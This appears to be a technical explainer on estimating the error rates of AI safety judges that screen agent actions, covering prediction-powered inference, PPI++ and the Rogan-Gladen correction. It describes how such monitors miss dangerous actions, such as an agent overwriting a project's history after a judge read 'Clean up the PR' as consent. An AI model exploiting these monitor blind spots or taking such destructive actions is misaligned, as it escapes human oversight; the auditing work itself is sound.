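Anthropic published two error rates for auto mode, 0.4% for wrong blocks and 17% for missed dangerous actions. The first is much more precise because it rests on 10,000 real actions, while the second rests on only 52. If 0.4% means 40 actions, the exact interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. If 17% means 9 of 52, the interval is roughly 8% to 30%.

Anthropic explains that the set is small because each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to record it. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of 17% would take about 217 dangerous actions, and auditors would have to label about 217,000 randomly sampled actions to find that many. A company that wants to estimate its miss rate this year therefore has to collect dangerous actions some other way.

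The interval leaves out uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the cases. The set contains only actions that somebody refused or flagged, so it lacks dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the judge tends to overlook the same actions, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this set while designing the judge, for example to tune its first stage and decide what information it should see. Reusing a test set this way usually makes results look better than they would on new cases. On a third set, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the judge's miss rate is 5.7%, with a narrow interval of about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated these cases itself and they cover only one kind of danger.

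Judging from the published figures, the actions that the judge's first stage flags and its second stage clears would make a good stratum to oversample when looking for misses. The first stage is a fast filter, told to block when in doubt, that flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The slower second stage reasons about each flagged action and clears most of them, which lowers wrong blocks to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. So about 10 of the 17 percentage points come from actions that the second stage cleared. This group includes only about 8% of the harmless actions that reach the judge but, if the 52 actions are typical, about 60% of the misses.

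Anthropic's own review of the misses supports the same conclusion. In most of those it examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The other 40% or so of the misses were never flagged, and estimating how common they are requires labels from the large unflagged group.

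### A gate that flagged nothing

The rule of three applies when human labels show no disagreement, and it can be badly misleading if applied to a judge's own verdicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate decided whether each conversation had passed. It flagged none in one batch of 100, but a human analyst who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

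Applied to the gate's results, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the gate flags fewer than 3% of conversations. An operator who saw only those results might mistake this for a limit on how often orders go wrong, which the results don't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also put a limit on the gate's sensitivity. It caught 0 of the 23 defects, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 13%, and the Wilson interval ends at 14.3%. The gate's design is more informative than either limit. A language model judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The gate did not use the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents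 of the cart, and the gate passed all 220. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not responded.

The zero is therefore weak evidence about whether language models can spot such defects. This judge often spotted them, but nobody had connected it to the gate. More conversations would have lowered the statistical limit without revealing the cause, which the researchers found by reading the code and the logs. The 23 defects don't show how often real orders go wrong, because the conversations came from a test program designed to include many difficult situations.

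Human reviewers miss defects too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's scores or the gate's decisions. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

A clean sample sets a weaker limit when labellers miss disagreements. If they notice only a share *s* of the real ones, then *n* clean labels put the rate below about 3/(*n* × *s*) instead of 3/*n*. Epping and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed about half of the rare cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them beforehand how rare these were. If labellers missed half of the disagreements, 400 clean labels would rule out only rates above 1.5%, instead of 0.75%. Planted actions with known answers give an estimate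 of *s*, but only a rough one unless there are many of them. Labellers who catch all of 20 planted actions might still be missing 14% of the real disagreements.

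## Prediction-powered inference: combining a few human labels with many model verdicts

So far, the judge's verdicts have mostly helped the auditor decide which actions to label, but they can also go into the estimate itself. In the invented month, counting the verdicts puts the human block rate at 2% instead of the true 3%, but with no sampling error. The estimate from the 400 human labels is right on average but has a standard error of 0.85 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the count of verdicts and uses the labels to estimate the error in that count.

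### The estimator

Let *yᵢ* be 1 if a human would block action *i* and 0 if not, and let *fᵢ* be 1 if the judge blocked it and 0 if not. The judge's error, *yᵢ* − *fᵢ*, is 1 for a missed action, −1 for a wrong block and 0 when the two agree. With *N* actions in the month and *n* in the audit, the PPI estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *fᵢ* over all actions + (1/*n*) × the sum of (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) over the audited ones.

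A typical sample of 400 contains six missed actions and two wrong blocks, so the average error is (6 − 2)/400, or 1%. Adding this to the 2% from the verdicts gives 3%.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge. Over the whole month, the average human label equals the average verdict plus the average error, because the verdicts cancel out. The auditor knows the average verdict exactly, and a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error. If the judge blocked every action, the average verdict would be 100% and the average error would be −97%, so the estimate would still average 3%.

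PPI corrects for chance differences between the sample and the full month that show up in the judge's verdicts. Suppose the sample of 400 happens to contain 12 actions that the judge blocked, ten of them rightly, plus the usual six that it wrongly allowed. The human labels alone would then give 16 blocks in 400, or 4%. But the judge blocked 3% of the sample and only 2% of the month, so PPI subtracts the extra percentage point and estimates 3%. PPI can't correct for chance differences that don't show up in the verdicts. If the sample contained the usual eight blocked actions, six of them rightly, but ten wrongly allowed actions instead of six, both methods would give 4%.

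Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They acknowledge that its formula for averages is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already knew, and they extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. One of their experiments used 1.36 million galaxy images that volunteers had labelled. They hid most of the labels and had a vision model predict which galaxies have spiral arms. To show that more than a fifth of the galaxies have them, they needed 449 human labels without the predictions and 189 with PPI. A confidence interval that treated the predictions as the truth did not contain the true share. Across six such applications, PPI reduced the number of human labels needed by between 15% and 60%.

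### When the verdicts help and when they hurt

In the invented month, the average verdict is known, so the PPI estimate varies from sample to sample only because the average error does. Its standard error is

√( Var(*y* − *f*) / *n* ),

where Var is the variance across actions. The judge's errors are nonzero on 2% of actions and average 1%, so their variance is 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0199. With 400 labels, the standard error is 0.71 points. The human labels themselves have a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, which gives the 0.85 points for labels alone. (If the *N* verdicts were only a sample from a longer stream of actions, the variance of the estimate would also include Var(*f*)/*N*, which is negligible when *N* is 100,000.)

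PPI does worse than the labels alone when the errors vary more than the labels do. Since

Var(*y* − *f*) = Var(*y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*y*, *f*),

where Cov is the covariance, this happens when Cov(*y*, *f*) / Var(*f*) is below one half. For yes-or-no verdicts, that ratio is the difference a block verdict makes to the chance that a human would block. In the invented month, a human would block 75% of the actions the judge blocked and 1.5% of those it allowed, so the ratio is 0.73. When human blocks are rare, PPI therefore starts to hurt roughly when more than half of the judge's blocks are wrong.

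Suppose a more cautious judge made the same 1,500 correct blocks but 3,000 wrong ones instead of 500. An operator who worries about missed actions might well choose this judge. But the standard error of PPI would be 1.06 points, and the auditor would do better to ignore the verdicts and use the human labels alone.

### PPI++ and the weight on the verdicts

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that sets how far the estimate relies on the verdicts. The estimate becomes

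average human label in the sample + λ × (average verdict in the month − average verdict in the sample).

With λ = 0 this is the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The difference in brackets averages zero over many samples, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

( Var(*y*) − 2λ Cov(*y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*) ) / *n*,

which is smallest at

λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / Var(*f*).

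(When the *N* verdicts are a sample, the best λ is smaller by a factor of 1 + *n*/*N*, which hardly matters here.) At the best λ, the variance is (Var(*y*) − Cov(*y*, *f*)² / Var(*f*)) / *n*, which is never larger than the variance from the labels alone. In the invented month, the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.0196 and a covariance of 0.0144 with the human labels, so the best λ is 0.73 and the standard error is 0.68 points.

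| Standard error with 400 labels, in points | Labels alone | Plain PPI | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the invented month | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 (λ = 0.73) |
| Cautious judge with 3,000 wrong blocks | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.79 (λ = 0.32) |
| Judge that blocks a random 2% | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.85 (λ = 0) |

PPI++ improves most on both plain PPI and the labels alone when the judge is mediocre. In one simulation, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic made predictions by adding noise to the true values. When the noise was as large as the spread of the values, plain PPI was no better than the labels alone. Setting λ to one half, the best value in that case, halves the variance.

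For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is exactly as precise as grouping the actions by verdict and labelling the same fraction of each group.

A typical sample gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7% from the labels alone, 1.6% to 4.4% from plain PPI and 1.7% to 4.3% from PPI++. These intervals assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is doubtful with only about 12 human blocks and eight disagreements in the sample. Across the possible samples, the plain PPI interval misses the true rate of 3% about 6% of the time, close to the nominal 5%. But in four-fifths of those misses the interval is too low, which makes the agents look safer than they are.

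With 100 labels, the interval misses the true rate more than a fifth of the time. Its upper end falls below 3% whenever the sample contains no missed action, because the auditor then has no evidence that the verdict count is too low. The simple interval from the 100 labels alone is about as bad.

### Why the judge can't predict its own disagreements

PPI does not also sharpen the estimate of the disagreement rate when the judge's verdicts are the predictions. Each verdict is the judge's prediction of the human label, so the predicted disagreement is zero for every action. PPI then adds the average disagreement in the sample to zero, which gives the estimate the auditor already had, with the same standard error of 0.70 points. The verdicts carry a little information about disagreements, but using it helps no more than sorting a proportional sample by verdict did.

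To do better, the auditor needs a separate prediction of where the human would disagree. One source is the judge's confidence. If the judge is 60% sure of a verdict, the predicted chance of disagreement is 40%. These predictions needn't be accurate, because the human labels correct their average and λ rescales them. Another source is a second judge. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the estimate is still unbiased, but the second judge adds little information.

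The earlier risk score flagged 5,000 allowed actions, of which 1,200 were misses. Treating each flag as a firm prediction of disagreement raises the standard error from 0.70 to 1.06 points, because three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Using the best λ, 0.23, lowers the standard error to 0.65. If the auditor could instead predict the right disagreement rate for each group (25% for blocked actions, 24% for flagged ones and 0.3% for the rest), the standard error would fall to 0.63.

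All of these gains are small compared with the gain from using the same score before labelling starts. If the auditor uses it to divide the 400 labels optimally between the three groups, about 42, 103 and 255, the standard error is 0.41 points. PPI can correct for a random sample that happens to contain too many flagged actions, but most of the sample's labels still go to actions with almost no chance of a disagreement.

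### Ranking search engines with 30 and 100 labels

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied PPI to product search at Amazon. A common measure of search quality is Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. People label individual products, but Precision@K describes a whole query, so the judge's predictions about products have to be combined into a prediction for the query. A catalogue of millions of products has too many possible patterns of relevance to work with, so *PRECISE* uses only the K products on the results page, which have 2ᴷ patterns. For Precision@K, even these don't need to be listed, because the expected value is the average of the judge's K relevance probabilities.

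*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates the precision of the top four results on a public set of shopping queries. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 other queries cut it to 3.50, which would take about 48 queries with human labels alone. The Sonnet verdicts cost $946. Verdicts from Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, cost $79 and cut the standard error to 3.86.

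Using only 3,000 of the 60,000 verdicts gave nearly the same standard error, and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. Once there are 100 verdicts for every human label, the Var(*f*)/*N* term is tiny, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

In a production search system, the method ranked three versions using 8,400 model verdicts and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours to produce. A later experiment on real customers confirmed the ranking, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%. A random guess would rank three versions correctly one time in six, so the match is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. Divekar says the judge's scores alone couldn't separate the versions because the judge inflated all three by similar amounts. Equal inflation would have preserved the gaps between them, so the judge presumably also shrank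 those gaps.

PPI can also be used to compare models. *AutoEval Done Right*, an ICML 2025 paper, uses it to rank computer vision models and to evaluate models that predict how well proteins function. The paper also applies PPI to language models, with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. There, each case is a pair of answers, the human label is the person's choice, and the model's prediction of that choice serves as the verdict.

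### Stratified PPI

A single λ is a compromise when the judge is better at some kinds of cases than others. Stratified PPI runs PPI++ in each stratum with its own λ, then averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of all cases.

Suppose that 20,000 of the month's actions affect shared systems and 80,000 stay within the user's own project. On shared systems, a human would block 2,000 actions, and the judge blocks 1,300 of these and 100 that a human would allow. Within projects, a human would block 1,000 actions, and the judge blocks 200 of these and 400 that a human would allow. The best λ is 0.89 for shared systems and 0.32 for projects. Dividing the labels between the two strata in proportion to their size lowers the standard error of the estimated human block rate from 0.68 percentage points without strata to 0.65. The best split, about 125 labels for shared systems and 275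 for projects, lowers it to 0.63.

In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) compared several versions of PPI on a task close to the invented example. Their software library, GLIDE, collects methods from separate papers. They tested it on R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had marked as safe or risky. The experts marked 52.5% as risky, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, marked about 65.5% as risky. The researchers kept a random 100 of the expert labels, hid the rest, estimated the risky share, and repeated this 1,000 times.

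| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Labels needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 16.4 points | 100 |
| PPI++ | 13.7 points | 143 |
| PPI++ with more labels where the judge was unsure | 13.5 points | 148 |
| Stratified PPI++ | 13.1 points | 157 |

The strata were the five kinds of application the agents worked in, such as finance or programming. The intervals from all four methods contained the true rate about as often as they should. An interval from the verdicts alone was only 6.6 points wide, but its centre was 13 points too high.

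Martinon and colleagues advise having at least 50 labels in each stratum before relying on intervals like these. Their own test worked with an average of 20 per stratum, probably because R-Judge is an easy case. About half of its conversations are marked risky, so 100 labels include about 52 risky ones. The same number of labels from the invented month would include three actions to block. In the example with shared systems and projects, a proportional sample of 320 project actions would contain about four that a human would block, far too few to estimate a separate λ.

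### What it costs to estimate λ

The standard error of 0.68 points assumes that the auditor knows the best λ. In practice, the auditor has to estimate it, usually from the same few labels.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, point out that the best λ is the slope of a regression line that predicts the human label from the verdict, and that this slope is erratic when fitted to a handful of points. They tested the effect of this on more than 50,000 answers from various language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers to estimate how often each model refused. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ reduced the error by about 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others.

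Eyre and Madras suspect that PPI++ fails when the verdicts vary too little. The formula for λ divides by the variance of the verdicts, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. In a pair of cases they compared, the variance was half as large where PPI++ failed as where it succeeded. Verdicts vary little when blocks are rare. Their variance is 0.0196 in the invented month, compared with 0.25 for a judge that blocks half of all actions. To fix this, Eyre and Madras borrow a technique from ridge regression and add a constant to the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero. Where PPI++ had done worse than the labels alone, this version did about 10% better than the labels alone. The benefit was largest at around 20 labels and faded as the sample grew.

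*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in the *PPI++* abstract, that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", holds only for large samples. The paper derives the exact variance of a cross-fitted version of PPI++, which splits the labels in half and uses each half to set the λ for the other. If the verdicts are pure noise, estimating λ from *n* labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(*n* − 2), which adds 7% at 30 labels and 0.5% at 400. If labels and verdicts are normally distributed, cross-fitted PPI++ has lower variance than the labels alone when their correlation exceeds 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), or 0.28 at 30 labels.

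Estimating λ adds little error with bell-curve data, but it is much harder when blocks are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that an estimated λ did almost as well as the ideal one even with 20 labels, in simulations that used bell-curve data. In the invented month, the correlation between verdicts and human labels is 0.60, for which the bell-curve rule requires only ten labels. But when the general formula from *No Free Lunch* is applied to the month's actual counts, cross-fitted PPI++ needs about 220 labels to beat the labels alone, and about 1,700 to beat plain PPI. With 400 labels, its standard error is 0.78 points, compared with 0.71 for plain PPI.

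This is because the estimated covariance depends on the six or so sampled actions that both the judge and the human would block. Using all 400 labels both to set λ and to make the estimate also biases the estimate downward. When a sample has too many blocked actions, λ tends to be too large and PPI++ subtracts too much, and when it has too few, λ tends to be too small and PPI++ adds too little. By Mani and colleagues' formula, the estimate for the invented month would average about 2.8% instead of 3%, which is 0.18 percentage points too low.

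The usual intervals don't reflect this. They are calculated as if λ were known beforehand, so they are always narrower than intervals from the labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. On protein data where predictions and labels had a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. Cross-fitted intervals and those from the labels alone contained it more often.

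When blocks are rare, an auditor can avoid most of the trouble by choosing λ before seeing the labels, for example from earlier audits. The choice needn't be exact, since any λ between 0.5 and 1 gives a standard error between 0.68 and 0.71 points in the invented month. Alternatively, the auditor can divide by the variance of the verdicts in the sample instead of in the whole month. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means estimating the human block rate separately among blocked and allowed actions, then weighting the two rates by the known shares of those actions. That gives a standard error of 0.69 points and almost no bias.

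### Too few labels, or too much agreement

Arawjo's evalstats package adjusts λ for how uncertain its estimate is and reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo based that minimum partly on his simulations and partly on Eyre and Madras's results, and he advises collecting at least 30 labels for each condition in a comparison. Both numbers make sense for essay scores or quality ratings, where every label carries some information, but they are much too low for rare events. A random sample of 30 actions from the invented month contains, on average, less than one that a human would block, and 40% of such samples contain none.

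All 30 labels can also match the judge's verdicts, as they do in 55% of samples from the invented month. Every error in the sample is then zero, so plain PPI makes no correction for the judge's errors and adds no uncertainty for them. Its estimate of the human block rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1.9% to 2.1%, although the true rate is 3%. PPI++ does worse if neither the judge nor the human would block any of the 30 actions. The estimated covariance is then zero, so λ is zero, and the estimate is the sample's own block rate of 0%, with a standard error of zero.

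Arawjo warns that evalstats doesn't yet guard against this. Until it does, he suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set for each condition, one that the judge wrongly blocks and one that it wrongly allows. The two errors cancel, so the estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval no longer collapses. In the example, plain PPI would still give 2%, with an interval reaching 10.7%. That upper end is close to the exact limit for a clean sample, since 30 matching labels show only that the judge and the human disagree on less than about 9.5% of actions.

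## Correcting verdicts with the judge's known error rates

PPI requires fresh human labels from every new set of cases, but an older method can reuse labels from earlier sets. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, where a test gives some healthy people positive results and some sick people negative ones. A health agency that knows how often the test makes each mistake can estimate the share of people with the disease from the share of positive results. An auditor can apply the same method by treating the judge as the test and a block as a positive result.

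### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Let *x* be the share of actions a human would block and *y* the share the judge blocks. The identity used earlier to explain J links the two:

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

Collecting the terms in *x* gives *y* = (1 − specificity) + J × *x*, and therefore

*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) / J.

In the invented month, the judge blocks 2% of actions, with a specificity of 99.485% and a J of 0.495. Dividing the numerator, 1.485%, by J gives the true rate of 3%.

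*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge's uncorrected block rate equals the true rate at only one value. For this judge, that value is about 1%. The judge blocks too many actions when the true rate is lower and too few when it is higher.

### Small errors in specificity, large errors in the estimate

The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled cases. A random sample of 400 actions typically contains 388 that a human would allow, and the judge wrongly blocks two of them. If the sample contained no wrong blocks, the formula would estimate that a human would block 4% of actions instead of 3%. With four wrong blocks the estimate would be 2%, and with eight it would be negative. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating how common a disease is, describes the same pattern: when few people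 are ill, specificity accounts for most of the gap between the observed rate and the true one.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of criticisms from peer reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. When the judge flags less than 3.2% of a group of pairs, the formula gives a negative number, which they replace with zero. But this cut-off is the judge's false-positive rate, estimated from only three false alarms in 94 pairs, and its exact confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 9%.

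If the auditor has *N* verdicts, and labels on *m*₁ actions a human would block and *m*₀ a human would allow, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ *y*(1 − *y*)/*N* + (1 − *x*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *x*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / J².

Dividing by J² makes the corrected estimate much less precise when the judge is weak. A J of 0.5 doubles the standard error, and a J of 0.1 multiplies it by ten. In the invented month, where the auditor has every verdict and the *N* term drops out, 400 random labels give a standard error of 1.13 points. That is larger than the 0.85 points from the labels alone, and slightly larger than the one-point error in the judge's raw block rate that the correction is supposed to remove. Fiedler notes that veterinary epidemiologists have known since 2003 that the corrected estimate can be worse than the raw one.

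Lee and colleagues reduce the variance by choosing how many labelled cases of each kind to use. The auditor labels a pilot set of about ten of each, then sets

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*y* − 1) × √( (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ).

For the invented month, this ratio is about five to one, or 333 harmless actions and 67 that a human would block. The standard error falls only to 0.85 points, the same as with the human labels alone. Random sampling would also take more than 2,000 labels to find 67 actions that a human would block, so the auditor would need a stock of known cases, such as past incidents.

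The formula fails when the judge flags nothing, because the numerator is then zero or negative regardless of the true rate. This happened with the ordering agent's gate, which passed 100 conversations in which an analyst found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. That is true for their gate, because its sensitivity may have been zero. If earlier labels had shown that it caught at least 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 would have implied a defect rate of at most about 15%.

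They also apply the formula to the case of a gate that flagged 10% of conversations. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This is only an illustration, since they never measured the specificity.

### The same labels go further with PPI

PPI still works when the judge flags nothing, because its estimate is then the average human label. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a random labelled sample, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either.

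For yes-or-no verdicts, the difference depends only on the correlation ρ between verdicts and human labels. If *s* is the standard error from the labels alone and verdicts are plentiful, then

- PPI++ has a standard error of *s* × √(1 − ρ²), and
- the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of *s* × √(1 − ρ²) / ρ.

In the invented month ρ is 0.60, which gives the 0.68 and 1.13 points. The Rogan-Gladen estimate beats the human labels alone only when ρ is above 0.71. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

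In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. With labels on a tenth of the comparisons, or 40 to 50 votes, the 90% intervals were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they covered so much of the range from 0 to 100% that they were almost no use for telling which model was better.

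### What has to stay the same when calibration is reused

There is little reason to use the older formula when the labels come from a fresh random sample. Its advantage is that it can also use labels from another source.

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labelled cases as in the rest. This holds, apart from chance differences, when the labelled cases are drawn at random from the cases in question, but it may not hold when the labels come from another month. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, which can hold even when the true rate differs between them.

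Suppose that next month the agents become more reckless and a human would block 6% of their actions. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will block 3.48%. An auditor who applied last month's PPI correction of one percentage point would estimate 4.5%, while the formula, with last month's error rates, gives 6%. Lee and colleagues ran simulations where the true rate was 50% and the rate in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%, and the formula was the only estimator they compared that remained unbiased.

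Reuse also lets labels accumulate. After a year of 400 labels a month, the auditor could estimate the judge's error rates from 4,800 labels. The standard error for the next month would then be about 0.33 points before anyone labelled a new action, half that of PPI++ with 400 fresh labels.

The correction assumes that the judge keeps making each kind of mistake at the same rate. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. But a judge's error rates also depend on what it reads. In the earlier example with two agents, the judge wrongly blocked twice as many of the second agent's actions, although a human would block 3% of each agent's. With the first agent's error rates, the formula gives 4% for the second agent, which widens the false gap between the agents from half a percentage point in the raw block rates to a full point.

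If the labels come from one agent and the verdicts from another, the error in the second agent's estimate is

[ *x* × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − *x*) × (change in specificity) ] / J,

where J is the value measured on the first agent. Fiedler derives this and proves that switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid it. To estimate one agent's rate without bias from another agent's labels, PPI++ has to use a λ of 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the invented month λ would have to be 2.02, although the value that minimises the variance with fresh labels is 0.73.

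### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler first simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on both models, its raw verdicts were already biased. The estimate with shared calibration became more biased as the difference in J grew. When J was 0.3 higher on the second model, this estimate had more bias and worse coverage than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with labels from both models stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

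The simulations suited PPI++, so the test on real answers is more informative. Fiedler used the MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B that had given such different values of J in biology. Each judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen estimate used only the labels on Qwen's answers, as a company might if it had labels for its current model and wanted to assess a new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

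| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True gap | Raw verdicts | Calibration from Qwen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.76) | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
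| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but correcting its score with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers made it look far worse, with an interval for the difference that was far from zero. The judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It marked 70% of Gemma's answers correct. With the error rates from Qwen, the formula gave Gemma an accuracy of (0.70 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.38, or about 24%, when the true figure was 77%. When each model had its own calibration, the interval no longer falsely excluded zero, but it was very wide, from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

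PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap, and one of its two intervals is entirely above the true value. Fiedler attributes the error to the poor judges. Chance could also explain it, because both rows come from one random split of the questions and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when J is this low.

The maths results are more worrying for reusing calibration. Fiedler suggests comparing J between the two models beforehand, and in biology this gave a clear warning. In maths, the difference in J could have been chance for both judges, yet the borrowed calibration produced a significant gap between two equally good models. The check is even weaker when disagreements are rare. In the example with two agents, J is 0.495 on one and 0.490 on the other. No realistic audit would detect that difference, but it is enough to move the estimate from 3% to 4%.

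*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested reusing judges' error rates across successive versions of coding agents. It covered 20 pairs of versions and 250 programming tasks, and used software tests instead of people to determine whether each solution worked. Estimates of the gap between two versions based on three judges' raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase came from sampling noise, which dividing by J also magnifies. The correction failed in about a quarter of the bootstrap resamples because at least one estimate of J was zero or negative.

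Li also found that judges accepted a larger share of stronger agents' failed solutions. In a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which judges accepted its failures averaged 0.94. The sample is small, and the study can't establish the cause. But if stronger agents' failures are harder to spot, correcting a new version's results with old error rates will tend to overestimate its success rate.

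### When only a range is known

An auditor may not trust old error rates exactly but still believe they lie within some range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how to convert such ranges into a range for the true rate. Suppose that in the invented month the auditor is sure only that sensitivity is between 40% and 60% and specificity between 99% and 99.8%. Putting the extremes into the formula gives a true block rate between 1.7% and 4.5%. This result is about as wide as the interval from 400 human labels, and it is only as reliable as the evidence for the assumed sensitivity and specificity ranges.

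*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines ranges like these with fresh labels. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, with the error rates restricted to those ranges. Chen and colleagues' results imply that, without the ranges, the method is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

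The ranges can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the labels, as 75% credible intervals. A typical sample of 400 from the invented month would limit sensitivity to roughly 35–65% and specificity to 98.7–99.7%. Ranges made this way add no new information, but they keep implausible error rates out of the estimate when labels are few. They also introduce some bias, because a 75% interval will often exclude the true value. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. It is useful for someone who wants the best single estimate, but less so for an auditor who has promised a certain coverage, because an interval around a biased estimate can miss the true rate more often than it should.

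### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the operator only needs to show that the true block rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same identity to convert that limit into one on the judge's block rate. To show that a human would block less than 5% of actions in the invented month, the operator needs the judge's block rate to be below 0.5% + 0.495 × 5%, or about 3.0%. Their test then lowers this cut-off to allow for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

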